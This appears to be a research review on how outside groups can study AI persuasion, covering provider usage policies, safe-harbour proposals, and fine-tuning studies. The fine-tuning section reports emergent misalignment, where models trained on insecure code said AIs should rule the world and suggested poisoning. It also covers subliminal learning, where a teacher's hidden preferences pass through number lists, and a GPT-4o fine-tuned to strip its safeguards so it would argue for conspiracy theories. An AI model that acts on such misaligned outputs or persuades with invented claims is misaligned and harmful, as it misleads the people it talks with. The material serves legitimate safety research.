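Passing the automated checks does not mean the provider has approved the study. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. It also covers people who use Claude through another company's cloud. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it. Microsoft also has its own terms for anyone who trains OpenAI's models through its services.

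| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Prohibited, along with lobbying | No general ban; deceptive or disruptive uses prohibited | No general ban |
| Influence operations and deception | Prohibits manipulation, deceit, impersonation and election interference | Prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsorship and bots that claim to be human | Prohibits deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes |
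| Targeting | Prohibits classifying people by personal traits or inferring sensitive attributes | Prohibits building profiles to sell or share without people's agreement, where this serves a prohibited use | Prohibits using personal data without legally required consent |
| Training other models on outputs | Prohibited for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Prohibited for any AI model without prior authorisation | Not covered in this policy |
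| Research | No general exemption; case-by-case approval | No general exemption; prior authorisation for some activities | Exceptions possible for scientific purposes, at Google's discretion |

OpenAI bans campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. A study chatbot that argues for road charges therefore falls outside the definition, unless the city is about to hold a referendum on them. A chatbot that tries to persuade several thousand voters to support a candidate closely resembles the public-facing campaign chatbots that OpenAI prohibits. Paid participants in a closed study may not count as the public, but OpenAI does not address the case. A group that can choose its topics is safer choosing issues that are not on a ballot.

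Studies of targeting, which test whether a model persuades better when it knows its audience, face more obstacles. Researchers give the model each participant's age, party or personality. OpenAI prohibits using its services to decide which individual should receive which campaign message. Its general policy also prohibits classifying people by personal traits and, unlike its rules on faces and voices, this rule has no exception for people who consent. Asking participants for their party in a questionnaire helps because the model doesn't have to infer it, but the model still adapts its argument to a personal trait.

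OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" is the most awkward rule for this kind of research, and the company does not define the term. On most readings, measuring how persuasive a model could become is a safety test. OpenAI permits research, model evaluation and benchmarking in the same document, but only in the passage about training other models and within the limits set there. It can also grant exceptions to particular partners after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. A group that wants certainty has to ask for an exception in writing.

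Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) helps persuasion researchers by narrowing a ban on all lobbying and campaign content. Anthropic made the change partly because users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research. The current rules focus on deception, but they also cover products that use manipulative techniques "to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". It isn't obvious whether that includes a model rewarded in training only for changing opinions. Anthropic also requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans bots that pose as humans. Experiments that let participants believe they are talking with a person would conflict with that ban.

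Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict the use of their models' output as training data. If Claude produced the persuasive half of the 9,000 dialogues, the group needs Anthropic's authorisation before training GPT-4.1 or an open-weight model on them. OpenAI's restriction covers only models intended as substitutes for its own. A small model trained to argue about road charges is hardly a substitute, though OpenAI decides that too.

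Of the three, only Google mentions scientific purposes as a ground for an exception. But it says just that it "may" make one, and does not explain in the policy how to apply.

### What the providers enforce

The companies mainly describe enforcement against covert campaigns. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that its investigators look for deceptive election-related abuse and that it restricts or closes the accounts responsible. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* describes one case, in which a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a threat-intelligence team, and Google combines automated systems with human review.

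The model can also refuse requests that break a provider's rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports tests of its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Anthropic counted creating campaign content as legitimate, which confirms that it does not treat political persuasion as misuse in itself. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In longer simulated influence operations, both responded appropriately at least 90% of the time. The models might well also refuse to play an invented citizen in a persuasion study.

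None of this shows how often providers act against academics, and the best evidence is old and informal. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gathered researchers' experiences of testing AI systems for flaws, drawing mostly on their own work and that of their colleagues. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers whom the rules had deterred from starting.

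Published persuasion experiments with closed models show that such studies can be done. They are weaker evidence that providers tolerate them, since the researchers may have had permission or the provider may not have noticed. An account suspension would do more harm to a fine-tuning study than to one that only sends prompts, because the researchers would also lose access to the tuned model.

### Research programmes and ethics review

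Several developers run programmes for outside researchers. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found such programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere. Some programmes gave credits, which pay for ordinary use, and others gave deeper access to released models. The researchers complained that applicants often received no answer, and had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. The current terms of these programmes are unconfirmed.

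Credits would cover the $1,690 cost of the training job, but that is the smallest obstacle. They would not make a retired model trainable again or lift a usage rule. Some providers do relax safeguards for other subjects. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and OpenAI gives verified users access to advanced models for cyber defence. Neither company lists a similar programme for persuasion. Government institutes and auditors get deeper access under separate arrangements.

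A university study also needs approval from an ethics committee. That approval does not bind the provider, but it documents the kind of safeguards OpenAI says it considers when someone asks for an exception.

Fine-tuning complicates consent. The people whose dialogues go into the training file usually took part in an earlier experiment, and they need to have agreed that a company may process their words and that a model may be trained on them. They also need a deadline for withdrawing, because after the upload the researchers can no longer remove a dialogue's influence by deleting it from the file. They would have to delete the tuned model and train another one without that dialogue.

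In the new experiment, participants should know before they start that they will discuss a political issue with an AI system. Researchers can leave out which side it will take, to avoid influencing the answers, and explain this in a debriefing after the final rating. The debriefing should also correct any false claims the model made. Correcting them immediately may weaken the effect that a follow-up survey a month later is supposed to measure, but waiting until after that survey would leave participants misinformed in the meantime. Correcting factual errors immediately and accepting a smaller lasting effect seems more defensible.

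### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a standing commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers would then not need separate permission for each study. The proposal has a legal and a technical part.

In the legal part, a company promises not to sue. The main concerns are two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows them over bypassing technical protections. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised under the first law, give up its claims under the second, and waive any of its own terms that interfere with the research. The promise could not cover criminal charges, which only governments can rule out.

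Under the technical part, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal when it suspends one, and restore it if the research turns out to have been in good faith. It would also promise not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. Researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or exposing private data. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time made each company the only judge of good faith, which the proposal would rule out.

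One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so someone who breaks the rules gains nothing by the claim. This works for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for decisions about accounts, because a company that sees a suspicious model has to decide at once whether to stop it, and waiting for a review could let real harm happen. They therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys. The University of Michigan has already acted as such an intermediary for research with Meta's user data. The approving body would answer for any misuse, which might make it cautious. Longpre and colleagues also concede that a company could still choose only partners unlikely to criticise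 it.

The proposal also fits persuasion research imperfectly. Its rules come from computer security, where a researcher finds a flaw, reports it and gives the company 90 days to repair it. A finding that training adds 3 points to a model's persuasive effect is not a flaw that anyone could repair in 90 days. The people at risk are the participants, and an ethics committee protects them better than a disclosure deadline does. A safe harbour also protects only work that researchers are already able to do. It would keep OpenAI from suspending a group for testing GPT-4.1, but it would not require OpenAI to offer any model for training.

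Companies have adopted little of the proposal. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", but did not make clear what that includes. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024). Nearly a year after the original proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

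In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard text that AI companies can adopt to authorise good-faith testing. CyberScoop reports that the text builds on a 2022 decision by the US Department of Justice to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. It is unconfirmed whether any large AI developer has adopted the text, or whether OpenAI's 2024 extension still applies now that its usage policies prohibit unsolicited safety testing. A group planning to train a model for persuasion should therefore get written approval for that particular study before uploading the training file.

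## What safety studies have learned from hosted fine-tuning

Outside researchers have used hosted fine-tuning to study more than persuasion. Using OpenAI's service, they found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks, and that a model can pick up another model's preferences from lists of numbers. Both effects come from training, so prompting an ordinary model could not have revealed them.

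### Training GPT-4o on insecure code

Researchers call a model aligned when it behaves in line with the values and intentions of the people it serves. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported that they had undone part of GPT-4o's alignment by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples of bad code.

The researchers discovered the misalignment unexpectedly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In an earlier experiment, they trained a model to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The model then described itself as risk-seeking, although the training data never used words like "risk". Next, they trained a model on insecure code, which hackers can exploit, and asked it to rate itself. It rated the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment 40. The alignment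 score led them to test its alignment directly.

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the trained model questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should rule the world, and it suggested poisoning to a user who was tired of her husband. The researchers named this effect, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour, emergent misalignment.

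The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions afterwards, for the interesting behaviour they brought out, but had fixed the set of 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how common the effect is.

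Several comparisons help narrow down the cause. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers, and neither did versions trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce them. Betley and colleagues also tested jailbroken models, which they had trained to stop refusing harmful requests. These gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code. Size also seemed to matter, since GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates and GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code.

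Not everyone agrees that "misaligned" is the right word. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeats the experiment through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service with default settings. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the resulting model proposed making kindness mandatory, which is odd but hardly malicious.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested part of this explanation on a model outsiders could not use, a version of GPT-4o that the company had never trained to refuse harmful requests. At first, the model scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of bad answers in a few narrow areas. It became broadly misaligned only after they trained it on incorrect advice, so a lack of refusal training alone does not seem to explain the effect.

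### Repeating the experiment on open-weight models

The original study also included an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (The Decoder, *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*), which gave misaligned answers too. Schreiber and Goldstein later repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 other open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each open-weight model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for each.

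Each trained model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, three times each. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal of trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, and that it would track the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the gap between the two average scores:

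$$\Delta = \bar{a}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{a}_{\text{insecure}}.$$

The secure-code model is the right comparison because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment a little. The gap for GPT-4o was 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant gap in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed a significant gap in only one run.

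In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found the effect in all four large models they trained on the same code. GPT-4o scored the answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better alignment.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
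| GPT-4o (closed) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

It is hard to tell why GPT-4.1 stands out, because Costa and Vicente trained the Qwen models with low-rank adaptation but say they trained all the weights of the GPT models. The training method may explain some of the difference.

In early 2025, the effect was much easier to find in the closed model, GPT-4o. Miller and colleagues note that most of the open models in their study had between 7 and 70 billion weights. A group that fine-tuned one of those on insecure code might well have seen nothing and moved on. The two open-weight models that showed the effect reliably came out only after Betley's paper. GPT-4o also powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time, so the result applied to a widely used product.

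Schreiber and Goldstein have since studied open-weight models, which let them save copies throughout training. They found that the misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. OpenAI's service apparently saves too few checkpoints for this analysis, so for GPT-4o Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

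Costa and Vicente could likewise look inside only Qwen3-235B. They had it play 1,000 characters and found that its internal activity varied along fewer directions after the insecure training, as if the characters had become less distinct. Wang and colleagues, who had access to GPT-4o's internals, found a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour.

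From January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o experiment through OpenAI, though Microsoft's existing customers may be able to for a few more months. Anyone with enough computing power can still run it on DeepSeek-V3.1.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect in distillation that they call subliminal learning. Distillation is a common way to build a cheaper model, the student, by training it on the output of another model, the teacher.

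In a typical experiment, the researchers instruct the teacher to love owls and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on them. They fine-tune a second copy on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. When the researchers ask both copies for their favourite animal, the first is more likely to name the owl.

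The main experiments used GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) checked the result in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They left out GPT-4.1 because, they write, the service was no longer available, though active customers still had access. They used three small open-weight models instead and trained each student on 10,000 lists.

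The effect reappeared, and with politicians it was sometimes very large. One student, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour him. A simple statistical classifier could hardly tell the two kinds of list apart. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal, including when that animal was the dog or the elephant.

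The closed model added less here than it did for emergent misalignment, since a model with 7 billion weights is enough to show that the effect exists. GPT-4.1 provided evidence from a leading commercial model. Van der Weijden and colleagues concede that without it they cannot tell whether a difference from the original results comes from the choice of model or from a weakness in the finding, a question that will stay open after GPT-4.1 shuts down.

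Subliminal learning could also affect a persuasion study. If GPT-4.1 wrote the persuasive half of the 9,000 training dialogues, a second copy of GPT-4.1 trained on them might pick up political leanings that no reader could find in the text. The risk is clearest when the same model writes the dialogues and is trained on them, as in these experiments.

### How researchers use open and closed models

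Studies that fine-tune a closed model are rare. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families, such as Llama or Mistral. They kept the 258 that needed access to the weights, and sorted the ways of using a model into eight groups.

| Use | What researchers do | Needs the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
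|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model to a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analyse the model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Make the model smaller or cheaper to run | Always | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | Always | 16% |
| Continued pre-training | Broaden its general knowledge with large amounts of text | Always | 8% |
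| Combination | Merge models or parts of them | Always | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on different chips | Always | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the replies | No | Not counted |

For closed models, one review covered about 200 papers, of which 129 used GPT-4 or Claude 3, always by prompting rather than fine-tuning. Only a separate search found papers that had fine-tuned a closed model. There were eight, and all used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

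The 67% is a share of papers that Miller and colleagues selected because the research required model weights, so it does not mean that two thirds of all work with open models involves fine-tuning. The sample also ends before the discovery of emergent misalignment, and OpenAI's service offered only supervised fine-tuning at the time of those papers. Some of the reliance on prompting may reflect what providers allowed.

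The few fine-tuning studies were still informative. In one, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of hostile examples weakened its refusals, as did fine-tuning it on more than 50,000 harmless ones. Miller and colleagues argue, however, that providers reveal so little about the training process that most research using hosted fine-tuning has limited scientific validity.

### What researchers lose when a provider withdraws a model

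Once a model is withdrawn, researchers can't exactly repeat earlier results that used it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight model variants it tested disappeared a month after the measurements. The researchers could redo several analyses only because they had saved 293 of the raw outputs. A persuasion group should save every conversation and rating, the training file and the settings, so that others can at least check the analysis.

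A study may not be repeatable even if its model is still available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) describes attempts to repeat published software studies. Most of one study of code translation had used a retired model, and the parts that could be repeated gave very different results. Another paper had not recorded which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo it used.

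Losing access to a closed model can also affect studies of open-weight models, if the closed model did the scoring. Costa and Vicente used GPT-4o to judge the answers of all four of their models. Once GPT-4o is unavailable, nobody will be able to score new answers from Qwen on quite the same scale.

Repeating an experiment exactly matters less when other models show the same effect. It is worse for safety that outsiders cannot test a known effect on stronger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment tends to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models. If that trend continued, the newest closed models would be the most important to check. But the original experiment needs supervised fine-tuning, which no provider is known to offer for those models.

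Reinforcement learning may offer a partial way around this. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by training it with a grader that rewarded bad answers. An approved Microsoft customer could in principle try the same with GPT-5, but if the experiment worked, Microsoft might withhold the model for failing its safety test.

Persuasion studies may also lose the model they need for later conversations with the same people. Suppose a group wants to know whether three conversations, a month apart, change people's views more than one does. If OpenAI shuts down the group's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 after the first conversation, the group has to switch models and can no longer separate the effect of repeated contact from that of the new model. Such a study is safer with an open-weight model from the start, unless OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity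 covers fine-tuned versions.

### Whether open-weight models are enough

Most of this research arguably no longer needs closed models. Large open-weight models now show emergent misalignment, including some of its finer details. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. When instructions mentioned coding, misalignment in all three models rose with the share of insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned in the standard test whatever the mixture. Researchers can also study open-weight models more closely, and no provider can withdraw the weights.

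This case is stronger for questions about whether an effect exists and how it works than for questions about how large it is in a particular model. Tests of Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size, gave opposite impressions of subliminal learning, and only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open-weight models showed emergent misalignment reliably. Conclusions about GPT-4.1 drawn from a single open-weight model would therefore have depended heavily on which model was tested.

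*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the related point that the information available about a model determines what researchers can infer from it, and criticizes papers for often leaving the choice between open and closed models unexplained. In persuasion research, the choice depends on the claim. Researchers can use an open-weight model to test whether training on successful dialogues can make a language model more persuasive, but to measure how many percentage points the same training would add to GPT-6 Astra, they would have to train GPT-6 Astra itself.

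## Measuring persuasion by prompting alone, and telling refusal from inability

A research group that cannot fine-tune a closed model can still prompt it and test it on people. This works even with the newest models, which no provider is known to fine-tune for outsiders. In work that two research teams reported in 2026, commercial models with a well-chosen prompt were more persuasive than champion debaters. But when a model refuses its instructions or argues for the opposite side, the average change in opinion is a poor guide to how persuasive the model could be.

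### Prompted models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared commercial models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The first three used the standard before-and-after ratings for ten positions on British policy. Participants chatted with either a person or a model, without being told which.

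The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these three experiments, each was told to persuade with facts and evidence, the kind of prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study. The methods section mentions no persuasion training, so the results apply to the models as sold, with a good prompt.

The human persuaders had several advantages. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues everyone would argue, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each effect relative to the control group.

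| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | Models' lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues known a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
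| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead of 4.6 pp over the debaters (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) comes from an analysis that pooled the first three experiments. In the first experiment alone, where these debaters competed, the lead was 6.0 pp. The 4.1 pp figure for the coached debaters also comes from a single experiment, the second.

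Coaching did little to close the gap. The returning debaters practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be due to chance. No individual did better than the models: the best human estimate was 9.9 pp, while the models averaged 13.9 pp over the first two experiments.

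The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. Claude was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. A pound just received is easy to give away, so the result may not apply to larger sums.

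Most of the effect on opinions faded. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and the revised version adds a September follow-up in which 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their positions again after 5 to 10 months. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The models' lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no remaining effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

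Prompting alone was therefore enough to show that the models on sale in 2025 and 2026 could out-persuade experts in text, to estimate their persuasiveness precisely enough to compare them with different kinds of people, and to measure how quickly the effect wore off. It did not show how much more persuasive the models would become if trained to persuade. An outside group that wants to find out will also have to collect its own training data. Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with opinion change could help someone train a persuasive model.

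### How reply length and speed change the result

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the models in a separate condition, where software delayed their replies to human speed and the prompt asked for messages of human length. Without these limits, the models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write each message.

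The models followed the length instruction only loosely. The researchers therefore corrected the target every day. Let $\bar{E}$ be the average length they wanted, $p_t$ the share of the planned conversations completed by day $t$, and $\bar{M}_t$ the model's average length so far. The next target was

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words per message, and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations. The prompt then sets a target of $(51 - 0.4 \times 60)/0.6 = 45$ words, which brings the final average to 51 if the model complies. In the experiment, the constrained models averaged 55 words per message.

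Under this constraint, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 pp (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). At their usual length and speed, the same models were 4.2 pp more persuasive. A tester whose chat window allows only short, slow messages could therefore underestimate a model's persuasiveness by about 4 pp, which is nearly as large as the lead over champion debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

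Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the difference. Unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and constrained models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. The groups also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it suggests that false claims helped to persuade people. Participants rarely noticed the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

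A model can argue either side of a policy question such as road charges without inventing much, because there is real evidence on both sides. It has to invent more when it defends a claim that is probably false.

### Asking models to promote conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then exchanged up to ten messages with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated the theory again.

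There was no control group, so the results are changes in belief, including any drift, rather than persuasive effects as defined so far. Every participant whom a model had tried to convince of a theory then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims from the first. In the first two experiments, this left belief in the theory lower than it had been before the first conversation.

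The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove its safeguards, meaning its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. When this model argued for the conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, and belief rose by 11.9 points. The difference was not statistically significant. The standard model was about as willing to argue for conspiracy theories as the modified one, so there were few refusals for the further training to remove. That training was not meant to make the model more persuasive, so the result is not evidence of what persuasion training would do.

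In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average increase in belief fell to 4.55 points. When the model argued against the theories, it still lowered belief by about 11 points, roughly as much as before.

The fourth experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. As in the first two experiments, the prompt allowed the models to invent evidence. Of the conversations in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21.4%, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused outright in 15.6%. On average, belief fell by 14.0 points.

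| Model and instruction | Participants, both directions | Compliance when told to argue for the theory | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | About 97% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | About as high | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, true claims only | 818 | 85.2% | +4.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | About 320 of the 1,272 in the fourth experiment | 21.4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2's result of −14.0 is good evidence that it can persuade. It lowered belief by 14 points without being asked to, at least as much as GPT-4o did in the first two experiments when told to argue against the theories (about 12 or 13 points). Treating −14.0 as a score for persuasive ability would wrongly place GPT-5.2 far below GPT-4o. The result doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 would argue for a conspiracy theory if it tried.

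### Separating compliance from persuasive effect

The average can be split into its two parts. Let $c$ be the compliance rate, $E_1$ the average effect in conversations where the model complied, and $E_0$ the average effect in the others. Then

$$E_{\text{observed}} = c\,E_1 + (1-c)\,E_0.$$

Anyone who knows the overall effect, the compliance rate and the non-compliant effect can solve for the remaining term:

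$$E_1 = \frac{E_{\text{observed}} - (1-c)\,E_0}{c}.$$

In the experiment with the truth instruction, Costello and colleagues measured all three. The model complied in 85.2% of conversations, the overall change was +4.55 points, and the non-compliant conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. That gives

$$E_1 = \frac{4.55 + 0.148 \times 14.4}{0.852} \approx 7.8.$$

The estimate of $E_1$ is fairly secure. It varies only between 6.7 and 9.0 across the confidence interval for the non-compliant conversations, which is about −21 to −8. It also agrees with the paper's own comparison, in which the compliant conversations were 64% as effective as those with the standard GPT-4o, or about 7.6 points.

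The formula also shows why the effect fell from 11.9 to 4.55 points. About 4.1 points of the drop came from weaker arguments in conversations where the model complied, and about 3.3 points came from conversations where it did not comply. A tester who looked only at the overall figure would have thought the truth instruction weakened the model's arguments almost twice as much as it did.

For GPT-5.2 the same calculation is close to useless. The paper's main text gives no separate figures for its compliant and non-compliant conversations, so $E_0$ has to be assumed. If it was −14.4, as in the experiment with the truth instruction, then

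$$E_1 = \frac{-14.0 + 0.786 \times 14.4}{0.214} \approx -12.5.$$

If it was −20, then $E_1$ is about +8.0. One assumption implies that GPT-5.2 drives people away from whatever it argues for, and the other implies that it is about as persuasive as GPT-4o under the truth instruction. Changing the assumption by less than 6 points changes $E_1$ by more than 20.

In the formula, an error of one point in $E_0$ changes $E_1$ by $(1-c)/c$ points, which is 0.17 points at 85.2% compliance and 3.7 at 21.4%. The two errors are equal at 50% compliance. Below that, any mistake about the non-compliant conversations produces an error in $E_1$ larger than the error in $E_0$.

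Neither result for GPT-5.2 is easy to believe. It would be strange if arguing for a theory lowered belief by 12.5 points. But for $E_1$ to be above zero, the non-compliant conversations must have lowered belief by more than 17.8 points on average. If the outright refusals changed nothing, the conversations where GPT-5.2 argued against the theory must have lowered belief by more than 22 points, nearly twice the reduction from GPT-4o when it was told to argue against the theory. GPT-5.2 may be that good at correcting conspiracy theories.

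Another possibility is that some conversations counted as compliant did not stay that way. Costello and colleagues judged compliance by the model's first substantive reply, so a model that first supports a theory and later argues against it would count as compliant. An earlier version of the paper reports that GPT-4o often did this in the experiment with the truth instruction, turning to arguments against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Judging every reply would show how common this is.

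Separate figures for GPT-5.2 would help but would be imprecise. If the random assignment came out even, about 160 people talked with a GPT-5.2 that was supposed to argue for their theory, and it did so with only about 34 of them. If changes in belief among those 34 varied about as much as in the earlier experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the average change would extend roughly 6 points in each direction.

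### Why compliant conversations are a selected group

Even a precise value of $E_1$ would not show how persuasive a model would be if it always complied. Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose their own theories, and a model may well comply more often for some theories than for others. It might argue that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory but refuse to argue that the moon landing was a hoax. Theories with some evidence behind them would then make up a larger share of the compliant conversations.

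The choice of theory also affects how much people's beliefs change. In the first experiment, where the model almost always complied, belief rose by about 14 points for theories about the Kennedy assassination and by about 20 for theories about COVID-19. A model that complied only on COVID-19 would therefore look more persuasive than one that complied only on Kennedy, even if the two were equally skilled.

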